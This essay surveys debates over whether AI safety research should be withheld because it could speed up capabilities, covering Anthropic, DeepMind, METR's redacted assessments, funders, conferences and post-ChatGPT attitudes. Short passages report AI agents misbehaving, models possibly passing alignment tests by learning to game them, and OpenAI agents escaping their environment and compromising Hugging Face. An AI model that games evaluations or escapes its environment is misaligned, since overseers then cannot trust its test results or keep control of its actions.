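Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) sorted the company's research into three areas. *Capabilities* research makes models better at tasks in general. *Alignment capabilities* research produces ways of training models to be helpful, honest and harmless, such as RLHF and constitutional AI. *Alignment science* examines whether those methods work, and includes interpretability. Anthropic wrote that it generally does not publish capabilities research "because we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It also tried to be careful about demonstrating what its models could do. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, used it for safety research, and began releasing it once publicly available models had nearly caught up.

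Anthropic conceded that alignment capabilities research is often commercially valuable. It still counted RLHF as safety research because the company's later safety methods built on it. Anthropic added that if aligned models are worth more to customers, developers have a reason to spend more on alignment.

A reader on LessWrong thought Anthropic was being inconsistent. If releasing Claude in 2022 risked speeding up AI, publishing methods like RLHF might carry the same risk, since much of what made Claude useful came from RLHF and its variants. The reader suggested also holding back some interpretability research, citing Hyena. An Anthropic employee replied that the company doesn't regard any research area as automatically safe to publish. It weighs the safety benefit of each release against the risk of acceleration, and sends hard cases to a formal infohazard review. The employee thought it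 would be irresponsible to discuss in detail what the company considers safe. That is consistent with the policy, but it means outsiders can't judge whether the reviewers are too strict, too lax or swayed by the company's commercial interests.

A more basic criticism is that a single company can't keep its safety research separate from its capabilities work, however carefully it chooses which papers to publish. Anthropic argues that it has to study the most powerful models because some dangers may appear only in them and methods such as debate work only on large models. It therefore has to build such models, and everything its safety researchers learn is available to the colleagues who build the next one.

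The harm from a company's unpublished advances depends on how close it is to the leading developer. Suppose Anthropic is two months behind and privately finds a method that saves it one month. It is still a month behind, and the most advanced AI arrives no sooner. If the method saves three months, Anthropic takes the lead and the most advanced AI arrives a month sooner, even though Anthropic has published nothing. Withholding research therefore does most to prevent acceleration when the company is behind. Anthropic's models are now among the strongest available, so withholding its research prevents less acceleration than it did in 2022.

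Even an unreleased model can influence competitors. One LessWrong commenter suspected, with about 30% confidence, that somebody at OpenAI had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude and that this had prompted much of the work on ChatGPT.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has no public policy document explaining how it restricts its publications, so outsiders know about the restrictions mostly from its staff. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* interviewed seven current and former DeepMind research scientists. They described stricter vetting and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, according to an extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). Researchers often had to persuade several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. One current researcher could not imagine the company releasing the 2017 paper on transformers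 today.

Three former researchers said DeepMind was most reluctant to publish innovations that competitors could use, or results that made Google's Gemini models look bad. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to advancing AI research while balancing strategic and competitive interests, according to *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* relays a claim from the same investigation that the company also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. A purely competitive company might have been glad to publish that work, though it would also have had to consider how OpenAI would respond.

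The head of Iris.ai, a Norwegian company, feared that DeepMind's new research restrictions would keep it from releasing work like AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins (The Next Web, *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). She was concerned about the loss to science and industry. Someone who worries that advanced AI will arrive too soon might welcome the restrictions because they could keep such work from being published.

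Google's six-month embargo holds back competitors, but Google can use a method while they wait for the paper. The embargo therefore lengthens Google's lead, if it has one. By Bostrom's argument, a longer lead could make everyone safer if the leader uses the extra time for testing and controls. Google could also use it to release faster, and nothing in the reported rules prevents that.

### Telling caution from commerce

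A company would keep a cheaper training method secret whether it wanted to avoid speeding up AI or to beat its rivals, so outsiders can infer almost nothing about its motive from the secrecy. The motive matters because it affects what the company will withhold next. A company worried about acceleration has no reason to withhold a result that only makes its model look unsafe.

One way to tell whether a company withholds research out of caution or commercial interest is to look at how it handles safety findings that would embarrass it but not help anyone build a stronger model. Suppose an outsider initially thinks a company is equally likely to be mainly cautious or mainly commercial, and that a cautious company would publish such a finding 80% of the time and a commercial one 40%. If the company publishes the finding, the odds become two to one that it is mainly cautious. If the outsider learns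 that the company suppressed it, the odds become three to one that it is mainly commercial. But if both kinds of company would withhold a cheaper training method 90% of the time, withholding one does not change the odds.

Publishing embarrassing results doesn't prove that a company is candid, because outsiders normally see only the findings it publishes. A company that discloses two such results may have withheld eighteen others. It may also have disclosed them because a journalist was about to, or to make its other statements more believable.

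How a company advertises is another sign of whether it withholds research out of caution or for commercial reasons. Exciting demonstrations attract money and competitors, so a cautious company should limit them as well as what it publishes about its methods, while a commercial one would keep its methods secret but publicize its results. OpenAI's GPT-4 report looks commercial by this standard, since it omitted how the model was trained but covered its exam results in detail. But Christiano's argument for sharing measurements applies here too, because the public needs to know what models can do, and some of the best evidence is also good publicity.

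OpenAI's initial decision to withhold GPT-2 is easier to defend than its critics allowed, because the company eventually released the full model, which it would be unlikely to do if it were protecting a product. With GPT-4, OpenAI published some unflattering safety tests but cited competition as a reason for withholding other details. If former DeepMind researchers are right that the company blocked papers showing poor results for Gemini, DeepMind has the weakest claim to have withheld research to avoid advancing capabilities, since such results seldom show anyone how to build a better model. However, the researchers' claim is second-hand, and outsiders cannot compare the number of papers DeepMind blocked with the number it allowed.

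### Who controls what evaluators publish

An outside evaluator working inside a company can see some of what the company doesn't publish, so it matters a great deal whether the evaluator can publish it. In September 2026 Dario Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later. But both companies had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). The companies feared that evaluators could reveal trade secrets in their findings or take them to a rival. They had discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Another person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that an evaluator may need the information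 companies most want to protect in order to judge a model's risk.

Both companies disputed parts of this, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept a right to review and approve reports by new firms while they learned how its models work. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removed secret details, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts. The two people Reuters cited said that both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October. One of them said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

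A week later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a team from METR, the nonprofit formerly called ARC Evals, access much like an employee's. Anthropic said it could not publish all its safety information because some would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company can't veto METR's conclusions, but according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), it can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings.

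#### What Anthropic removed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, assesses how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It opens with a notice that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

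Anthropic here uses the capabilities spillover argument to withhold evidence about risk. The withheld material could also fairly be called a trade secret, since anything that speeds up other developers reduces Anthropic's advantage. Readers of the notice cannot tell whether concern about spillover or about competition led to a particular cut, and perhaps nobody at Anthropic had to choose between the two.

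METR had at least negotiated the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's conclusions depended on the redacted material. It listed the important kinds of evidence that it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they were meant to hide. Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing, which they cannot know about a paper that DeepMind never released.

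Redaction had mattered less that spring. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR said that, apart from the cases it noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. The autumn assessment dealt with how Anthropic does its research, which is much closer to what a competitor would want to know.

One difference between Anthropic's public and private statements is harder to explain by spillover. In August the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that exceeding two overall "seems plausible". METR calculated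 that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and thought that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

Knowing that the figure might be above two would not show a rival how to train anything. It might encourage a rival to spend more on automating research, but the public statement already did that. The omission therefore looks more like a wish to reassure people than an attempt to avoid acceleration. However, Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's account and chose not to redact this. It also let METR publish an unwelcome judgement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

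Anthropic's record on disclosing other embarrassing findings is also mixed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a failure that Anthropic itself disclosed in a risk report, partly, it said, to prompt other developers to check for the same problem. Anthropic redacted another incident in the same report. Claude's assessment, based on the unredacted text, was that the incident was important and that the company could publish it in some form. Outsiders don't know what happened, so they can't tell whether the redaction prevented harm or embarrassment. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of its board, had the power to order an outside audit but had not used it.

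### Total research transparency

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, proposed ending most of this secrecy. Its *Plan A* is an arms control agreement in which the United States and China regulate advanced AI together, so that neither has to cut corners for fear of the other. Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, identifies shared access to research as the main mechanism. The project summarises it as "We'll agree to let each other see all the AI research." If one party objects to what another is doing, they discuss it and may agree to ban it.

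Roughly, everyone could see anything an AI researcher can see, including training code, model designs and scaling curves, and run any experiment a researcher can run. The main exceptions are customer data, a small amount of other sensitive information, and model weights, which even the companies' own researchers could use only indirectly.

Ajeya Cotra of METR spent months on its spring report. METR had to limit its questionnaire for the companies to questions obviously connected to the risk of misaligned AI. It could ask whether a model reasoned in something other than English, but could not make open requests such as "describe your training process in detail". Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. Only a few people at METR could see and discuss all the material until the companies had finished their redactions. When other colleagues saw it, they raised many considerations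 that the small group had missed.

Cotra argues that under total transparency, scientists would not have to guess in advance which facts will matter. Checking that a company obeys a rule would be almost trivial, and researchers at competing companies, who have the expertise and a strong incentive, could report anyone who violated its spirit. A company would also find it much harder to build secret loyalties into a system that a government or army relies on.

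Cotra returned to the subject in September, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), after a series of incidents in which AI agents misbehaved. Many people were calling for outside auditors to verify that companies kept their safety promises. Cotra thought this was premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and a good score on an alignment test may only mean that the model learned to pass it during training. Cotra argued that an auditor can verify a claim confidentially if everyone agrees on what would make it true, but that otherwise the evidence has to be public so that scientists can argue about it.

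Plan A relies on a treaty to control the speed of AI development, and its designers expect openness to make the treaty enforceable. The case for withholding research assumes that developers will use whatever they learn to go faster. If the treaty holds, however, publishing a training method need not bring dangerous AI closer, because the signatories can agree not to use it.

If the agreement failed, every developer would have the same methods, and the close race that Bostrom feared would start with no developer far enough ahead to take extra time for safety work. Countries and companies outside the agreement could also use the published research. Publishing everything before the limits were in place would be worse, because developers could use the research to advance capabilities without restraint.

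Cotra acknowledges that full transparency would be politically difficult, since governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up enormously valuable intellectual property, and the United States would have to surrender much of its lead over China. Cotra instead expects a more limited system of outside auditing, which METR is trying to develop, but thinks anything short of full transparency will make it harder to know whether people can trust the most powerful systems.

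## How funders and conferences treated the question

AI companies pay for their own research, but independent researchers and academics need grants, publications or both. Funders and conferences could therefore influence what these researchers share by attaching conditions to grants or publication. Few of the conditions on record address the risk that safety research will advance AI capabilities, and most decisions about that risk seem to have depended on individual judgement.

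### What funders asked for

Of the funders, Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving) had the most money on which it could set conditions. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered about $40 million for technical safety research, mostly in grants of $50,000 to $5 million. The main call limits overheads to 10% of direct costs, but it has no rule on publication and no test for whether the research would also advance capabilities.

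Some of Open Philanthropy's preferences could still affect spillover from safety research to capabilities. In its guide to research areas, *TAIS RFP* (2025), it asked for studies of models that competently pursue forbidden goals. It was less interested in models that make mistakes, because it expected mistakes to disappear as models became more capable. This resembles Hendrycks and Mazeika's demand that safety research achieve more than ordinary progress would. But Open Philanthropy wanted to avoid paying for improvements that companies would make anyway, and a project that met this standard could still help those companies.

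In its main call, Open Philanthropy also set a high bar for proposals to design more transparent language models, the area closest to H3. It did not cite spillover as the reason, but it said the new designs need not compete with mainstream ones, and a company has little reason to adopt a design that can't compete. In a separate call that closed in April 2025, it offered grants of $200,000 to $5 million for work such as building harder tests of AI capabilities. It thus accepted Christiano's view that measuring capabilities is worth the risk of helping developers.

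The Long-Term Future Fund, which specialises in individuals and small projects, discussed spillover more openly. In 2023 a potential donor wrote on LessWrong that they would have sent the fund $300,000 to $400,000 that day, but suspected that AI safety was a front for advancing capabilities. One of the fund's grantmakers replied that they could not promise a donation would do more good than harm. The grantmaker said the most obvious way for a grant to backfire was by advancing capabilities more than safety. The grantmaker's colleagues were aware of the danger but probably disagreed about how much weight to give it, and the fund had not tracked well which grants turned out badly.

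The fund also had little time to investigate. According to *Reflections on my time on the Long Term Future Fund*, it received 878 applications in the year to March 2023 and funded 263. In September 2023, fund manager Linchuan Zhang opened a question-and-answer thread, where a colleague estimated that the fund had the equivalent of about 1.5 full-time staff. If each worked 1,800 hours a year, they had about three hours per application for everything, including correspondence. Open Philanthropy had only one person, Ajeya Cotra, working full-time on technical safety grants.

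The Long-Term Future Fund justified one grant partly by the danger of advancing capabilities. In *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 Grant Decisions* (2019), a fund manager defended paying for someone to study AI safety before starting a doctorate in machine learning. The manager feared that a conventional academic path could lead the person straight into capabilities research, which the manager considered generally harmful. The grant was the smallest of the round, and the manager was concerned about what the person would study rather than what they would publish.

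Refusals are harder to trace. The Long-Term Future Fund's *The Grant Decision Boundary* describes fictionalised versions of applications that the fund narrowly accepted or rejected, to protect the applicants. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many of the 615 unfunded applications, if any, were rejected over concerns that the research would advance capabilities. Funders may also give little explanation for the grants they make. A forum commenter pointed out that Open Philanthropy's 2022 announcement of a $10.7 million grant to Redwood Research was only two sentences long, covering the amount and what Redwood does.

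Refusing a grant because of spillover can also backfire. Another of the fund's managers knew people who were interviewing for capabilities teams at Anthropic because they wanted secure work close to safety and had found nothing else. The manager guessed that research aimed directly at a goal advances it about ten times as much as research that helps by accident. If that is right, refusing to fund a safety researcher speeds up capabilities when it raises their chance of taking a capabilities job by more than 10 percentage points. A funder who considers only the project will miss this effect.

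The Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed largely by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, asks several recommenders to assess applicants. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi (2025) describes giving low priority to talent programmes and other indirect work in that year's round, partly because other recommenders would probably favour such work. Zvi also advises donors not to fund organisations that do harm. A recommender who considered it harmful for safety research to advance AI capabilities could rate an applicant lower for that, even if the others did not.

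Public funders have their own reason to favour publication, since taxpayers expect to benefit from the research they pay for. Since 2022, UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder, has required journal articles based on its grants to be free to read as soon as they appear. But this rule covers only articles that researchers choose to publish, so it doesn't settle how the Alignment Project, the UK AI Security Institute's grant programme, would treat a finding that its researchers thought dangerous.

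### Paying for research that donors can't read

When MIRI made its research private by default in November 2018, donors had to decide whether to fund work they could not see. One writer on the Effective Altruism Forum compared AI safety charities every year, mainly by weighing their research output against their budgets. MIRI had published very little in 2018, so this method no longer worked.

One longtime MIRI donor agreed that researchers should not publish safety work that might advance capabilities, but saw that this put donors in a difficult position. Charlatans can exploit donors who fund secret work without being able to check it, but donors who refuse to fund it give researchers a financial reason to reveal dangerous findings. A team might also be silent because it has found nothing, because it enjoys believing that it has exciting secrets, or because it is doing something wrong.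 The donor decided not to give to MIRI in 2018, citing the lack of disclosure and MIRI's large budget and reserves.

It is hard to tell how many other donors reacted this way. MIRI (2018) reported raising about $4.3 million between 1 January and 25 November, but it announced the policy only three days before that period ended, so nearly all the money came from people who had not yet heard of the policy.

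Open Philanthropy increased its support for MIRI. In 2017 it had awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) records a further two-year grant, made three months after the policy, that eventually totaled $2.65 million. In 2020 Open Philanthropy gave another $7.7 million. MIRI calculated that the new grant and the remaining half of the previous one would provide $4.38 million a year for two years, about 60% of its expected budget.

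Open Philanthropy did not mention secrecy in either announcement. In both, it wrote that its view of the basic arguments for and against supporting MIRI had changed little and that a committee had set the amount. The grants show that secrecy did not disqualify MIRI, but not whether Open Philanthropy thought the secrecy wise.

### Votes, endorsements and past work

The committee consisted of Open Philanthropy staff and trusted outside advisers. According to Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support*, members read material from the organisations, discussed it, and voted on how to divide a fixed budget, with the option of saving some of it. Open Philanthropy then averaged the votes. If four members voted to give an organisation $3 million and a fifth voted to give nothing because its work was secret, it would receive $2.4 million, and outsiders would not learn that anyone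 had objected.

Open Philanthropy introduced the committee partly because it felt it was providing too little oversight. It also warned that individual donors sometimes overestimated how deeply it had investigated. This matters for anyone who treats a large funder's support as evidence that secret research is good.

The Long-Term Future Fund (2019) recommended $50,000 for MIRI five months after MIRI announced its secrecy policy. It kept the grant small because MIRI already had plenty of money. The fund manager who explained the grant did not mention the policy. They cited MIRI's earlier results, such as logical induction, the competence of its staff, and the support of other funders they trusted, including Open Philanthropy. They also thought MIRI had shown integrity by working on alignment when it brought little money or status, and took this as a reason to expect that MIRI would often be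 right even when they could not understand its decisions.

Endorsements are much weaker evidence if the endorsers rely on one another. Suppose a donor thinks there is a 50% chance that a secret project is good, and that a careful adviser would approve 90% of good projects and 30% of bad ones. One approval raises the chance to 75%. Three independent approvals raise it to about 96%. But if the second and third advisers approved only because they trusted the first, the chance is still 75%.

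A donor could avoid this problem by having someone read the research. The charity comparison suggested that major donors could see MIRI's private work and vouch for it to smaller ones. MIRI had not told the writer of any such arrangement. A briefing gives a donor more to judge than a reputation does, but the organisation chooses what to show, and most donors can't assess technical research. A briefed donor may also be unable to explain their verdict without revealing the private work.

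An outside specialist would be a better judge of MIRI's secret work, though in such a small field the specialist might well be a friend or rival of the researchers. The Long-Term Future Fund planned a similar arrangement in the same 2019 round, with MIRI researchers assessing the work of three people it was funding.

Past work is easier for outsiders to check, but it goes out of date. MIRI received its largest grant from Open Philanthropy months before it reported that its main secret project had largely failed. This doesn't prove that the grant was a mistake, but a donor who relied on the work MIRI published before 2018 could not have foreseen the failure. The writer also considered relying on employees to leak evidence of wrongdoing while keeping dangerous findings secret, but such leaks would not reveal that a project was merely going badly.

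### Impact statements and ethics review

Conferences mostly receive research that its authors already want to publish, so they have more chances to discourage publication than to encourage it. In 2020, NeurIPS began requiring authors to discuss the possible benefits and harms of their work, including "potential nefarious uses". *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) notes that authors could write that they foresaw no consequences for society.

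Reviewers that year could also flag a paper for ethical concerns, and the organisers sent flagged papers with strong technical reviews to a group of ethics advisers. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) reports that the advisers received 13 of more than 9,000 submissions. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised their impact statements or removed problematic datasets. It did not reject papers solely because of what their statements said, so admitting that a method would speed up AI would not have been enough to get a paper rejected.

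The organisers said little about the reasons for the rejections. One of the four could conceivably have been about speeding up AI progress, but the requests to remove datasets suggest more familiar worries, such as privacy.

NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist in 2021, and its guidance nearly excluded spillover explicitly. NeurIPS told authors to mention any direct path to a harmful use, such as a better image generator that people could use for disinformation. But they did not need to mention that a general method for optimising neural networks could help people train such generators faster. A later version included a question about safeguards for releasing models and datasets with a high risk of misuse. That question concerns dual use, so a paper that makes all training cheaper would raise no problem under it.

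Other conferences took up parts of the NeurIPS process. *Atomist or Holist?* (2022) reports that the computer vision conference CVPR "strongly encourages" authors to discuss the consequences of their work. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that three other major AI conferences, ICML, ICLR and ACL, also adopted norms that NeurIPS had introduced. In 2024 ICML offered authors a ready-made impact statement, which said that their goal was to advance machine learning and that no particular consequence needed highlighting. Someone worried that safety research also advances capabilities would see advancing machine learning as the main consequence to highlight.

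None of these rules calls for rejecting a paper because it speeds up AI in general. Such a rule would be hard to apply at a conference that selects papers largely because they advance the field. It would also often come too late, since many authors have already posted their papers on arXiv.

Vishwarupe and colleagues' proposal for NeurIPS would instead push researchers to disclose the evidence behind their safety claims. It would not affect researchers who withheld an entire discovery, or papers that make no claim about whether a model is safe, such as one on induction heads.

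### Needing a grant and needing a publication

A researcher who lives on grants can withhold a result that seems too useful to engineers, such as an explanation of how a language model copies a name, and still describe it in outline to a grantmaker or ask a trusted colleague to vouch for it. Withholding the same result is harder for a researcher who needs a university job, because conferences give no credit for unsubmitted papers.

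Grants don't always free researchers from having to publish. In 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund supported a doctoral student who had asked for time to think about alignment and to produce publishable material for a thesis. The manager who recommended the grant doubted that the student's line of research would lead to much, and relied partly on other researchers' opinions. A student with the same idea but no public work would have found it harder to earn their good opinion.

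Researchers also have to renew their grants. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call expected individual projects to last six months to two years, so a researcher who keeps results private must repeatedly persuade someone of their value. MIRI could raise millions for research that outsiders hadn't read partly because those outsiders had been reading its earlier work for years. A newcomer who withheld everything would have no earlier work to point to.

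## How attitudes changed after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and by spring newspapers and governments were discussing dangers that safety researchers had until then mostly discussed among themselves. Nobody seems to have surveyed those researchers about withholding results both before and after the release, so it is uncertain whether they became more or less willing to publish. In public, some came to argue that withholding a paper would make little difference compared with what the companies were doing. Others went well beyond caution about papers and called for a stop to the development of more powerful AI.

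### The mood before the release

According to *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026), a LessWrong post by a blogger popular with rationalists, most people in AI safety saw little chance of a global pause until about 2023. They prepared for a race instead, and hoped that the leading companies would take the danger seriously. For example, companies with a six-month lead could stop just short of superintelligence and spend that time on alignment research.

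AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* (December 2022) gives some reasons people had for not campaigning against AI progress. Coordinating the whole world seemed "wildly tricky" to them. They expected criticism to discourage mostly the friendliest and most careful companies, and reckless ones to reach advanced AI first. They also saw capabilities researchers as good friends of the safety community, whose goodwill might help persuade the companies to take safety seriously.

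For people who reasoned this way, keeping their own findings private was one of the few remaining ways to slow AI down, and it didn't require a treaty or offend their friends. This may partly explain why they argued so much about a question as narrow as whether to post an interpretability paper.

### Why publishing came to seem less dangerous

After Microsoft and Google began racing to sell chatbots, any boost a small safety group gave to AI capabilities looked minor by comparison. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for technical safety research offered about $40 million. Even if AI companies spent only $50 billion that year, a very low guess, that would be 0.08% of their spending. But money is a poor measure of influence, since a few researchers developed RLHF at little cost.

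Many people also assumed that the companies already knew whatever an outsider could tell them. This became more plausible when OpenAI left the training method out of its GPT-4 report, but it also became harder to check, because outsiders could no longer tell whether their ideas were new to OpenAI.

After ChatGPT's release, safety researchers also had more people to persuade. Academics who might now take up the subject needed published work to build on. Christiano argued in 2023, in making the case for sharing measurements, that governments needed evidence before they would act. Most researchers who gave Hobbhahn and Chan their opinions on interpretability that year also leaned toward publishing, except for the riskiest results.

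### Soares's request to stop

In May 2023, Soares's *Request* called pushing the frontier of AI capabilities "highly anti-social" and asked everyone doing it to stop. He suggested they work out how modern AI functions instead, preferably in the kind of closed network he wanted for interpretability. He thought people should build AGI eventually, but that building it before they understood what they were doing would kill everyone. He had drafted the post well before March, when the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Soares signed that letter.

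Soares aimed his request at people who advance AI capabilities directly and for their own sake. He exempted those who advance them as a regretted side effect of alignment work, so he was not asking researchers to publish less safety work. He told a commenter that he would make some of these researchers' trade-offs differently, but that he was not asking people to avoid everything with some chance of advancing capabilities.

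The commenter had asked about a plan that would bring dangerous AI closer if it failed, but would get people a tenth of the way to aligned AGI if it worked. The plan also had a 20% chance of showing regulators evidence of danger that would lead them to slow AI down. If such a plan brought dangerous AI two weeks closer, the regulators' response would have to delay it by ten weeks for the plan to break even on time alone.

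Other commenters thought the exemption gave people an excuse, since anyone working on capabilities could call the harm a regrettable side effect. Someone looking for a safety job asked whether the request ruled out building web pages for OpenAI or working for a hedge fund that invested in AI. One answer was to build products with existing AI but avoid even web or infrastructure work for a company advancing the frontier.

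Some readers rejected the aim of holding AI back. One argued that the goal was to advance alignment faster than capabilities, and that it would be selfish to gain a few months for people now alive at the risk of losing the future. Another thought that holding AI back was the antisocial choice because it prolonged misery that AI could end.

By 2024, MIRI had shifted from research to seeking a halt to AI development. This reduced the amount of secret research, since MIRI had fewer results to withhold, but it didn't make anyone more open. Others were still cautious about publishing, as Leake's post that year shows.

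### Impatience with caution

In October 2023 a LessWrong user mocked that caution in a post titled *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines*. The post criticized "individual withdrawal", in which worried people avoid AI jobs, drop promising lines of research or keep alignment results private. It did not object in principle to a slowdown imposed by governments or agreed between companies.

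Only people who worry about the danger will choose to withdraw, and the rest of the field will carry on, perhaps a little more slowly, with fewer cautious people in it. The writer expected this to leave fewer jobs for alignment researchers, because companies concerned about AI risk employ many of them, and to make governments less likely to act. Leading AI researchers, not Yudkowsky, headed the list of signatories to a well-known 2023 statement on extinction risk, and such people have influence because they advanced the field. The writer also argued that anyone who learns how to build an aligned general intelligence must learn something about building a general intelligence. A researcher who avoids everything useful for capabilities may therefore avoid everything promising for alignment.

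The post describes withdrawal as "highly entrenched" in the alignment community but gives little evidence that people were withholding safety research. Three of its four examples come from MIRI, and one of those is Thomas Kwa's complaint that the team had been too secretive. The fourth is advice from two people at Convergence Analysis, a research group, to choose safer topics than interpretability or to be careful about who sees the results.

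One commenter accepted most of these costs but defended withholding research case by case. For example, a researcher might have an idea that, if right, anyone building AGI will eventually have to discover. The researcher can keep thinking about it privately and discuss it freely once somebody else has published it. The commenter often did this and found it "super annoying and stressful", because they would never know whether they had decided correctly.

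Withholding an idea works best when it matters mainly to systems nobody has built yet. If safety researchers could use the idea now, withholding it delays their work. They may also wait indefinitely, because a company that discovers the idea may not publish it.

The post answered that most people would do more good if they stopped worrying about timelines and asked only how to reduce the risk. It argued that fear makes people doubt uncertain benefits while believing equally uncertain harms. A commenter replied that timelines matter because they affect the risk.

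### What alignment researchers told AE Studio

A survey a few months later suggests that alignment researchers were less worried about spillover than they thought their colleagues were. In early 2024, AE Studio, a company that also works on alignment, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and about 250 effective altruists who worked on other things. According to its *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, the company recruited nearly all of them through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and offered to donate $40 to charity for each eligible response. Respondents rated their agreement with statements on a five-point scale, then predicted how their own community would answer.

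Only the alignment researchers answered questions about capabilities. They generally disagreed that "alignment research that has some probability of advancing capabilities should not be done" and that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are "mutually exclusive goals". But they wrongly predicted that the community would see the two as incompatible. More than 60% supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, so their answers on capabilities did not come from enthusiasm for faster AI.

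AE Studio interpreted the responses to mean that researchers thought capabilities were advancing too fast for alignment research to add much to them. This is plausible, but they could have had other reasons. The first statement is so strict that even Soares could have disagreed with it, since he had said a year earlier that he was not asking people to avoid every action with some chance of advancing capabilities. Someone can also think that research should go ahead but that its results should stay private. The survey is therefore good evidence that respondents generally did not support a ban on risky alignment research, but weak evidence of their views on publication. Two respondents also found the wording of these questions unclear.

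AE Studio did not ask either group to predict the other's views. The effective altruists also misjudged their own community. They predicted that its members would rate the promise of work on AI risk at 4.43 out of 5 on average, but the average was 3.84. They expected AI risk and other threats to human survival to be the most popular causes, but respondents preferred global health and animal welfare.

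The alignment researchers' mistake could have affected what they published. Someone who believes colleagues disapprove of risky work may keep a result private, even if most would not object. Other researchers then see fewer such results and may take this as further evidence of disapproval. The survey did not test whether this happened.

A commenter who quit the questionnaire partway through suspected that it mostly attracted junior people with spare time. AE Studio replied that about 80% of the alignment sample had funding and about 75% had done alignment work for more than a year. It also reported that 18% led or helped lead an alignment organisation.

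### Changed minds and new members

The survey took place about 15 months after ChatGPT's release. About a quarter of the alignment researchers had been in the field for a year or less, and about 60% for less than two years, so roughly 25% to 60% of them had joined since the release.

With so many newcomers, a field's average opinion can change even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 60 of 100 researchers favoured withholding risky results in 2022. If another 100 people join and only 20 of them agree, support falls from 60% to 40%.

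AE Studio released the anonymised answers, so someone could compare newer respondents with those who had been involved for at least two years. But one group would have roughly 75 people and the other 50, so chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 18 percentage points. The comparison would also miss everyone who had left the field.

Alexander describes both kinds of change in views on strategy. From about 2023, people who had thought a global pause unlikely began to work for one. By October 2026, some newer members did not know that anyone had planned for anything else, while older members scorned the earlier plan. These are the impressions of one writer, who thinks the change has gone too far.

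Researchers who move from a university to a company may also publish less, even if their opinion about openness stays the same, because the company has a say in what they publish.

Among the people known to have changed their minds, Millidge moved away from secrecy, while Cameron D. became more cautious.

### The 2026 debate about slowing down

By mid-2026 many of the people building advanced AI were also asking for ways to slow it down. On 28 July employees of the leading companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement urging the US government to support international work on tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). A copy of the list made that day (akrolsmir, *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) has 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62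 from Meta. One was John Schulman, the researcher who Christiano thought would have arrived at something like RLHF anyway.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the signatories acknowledged no company could realistically slow down alone. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that pacing AI was in everyone's interest. In September, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed "for much longer". According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI had already paused some of its work on new models after its agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face.

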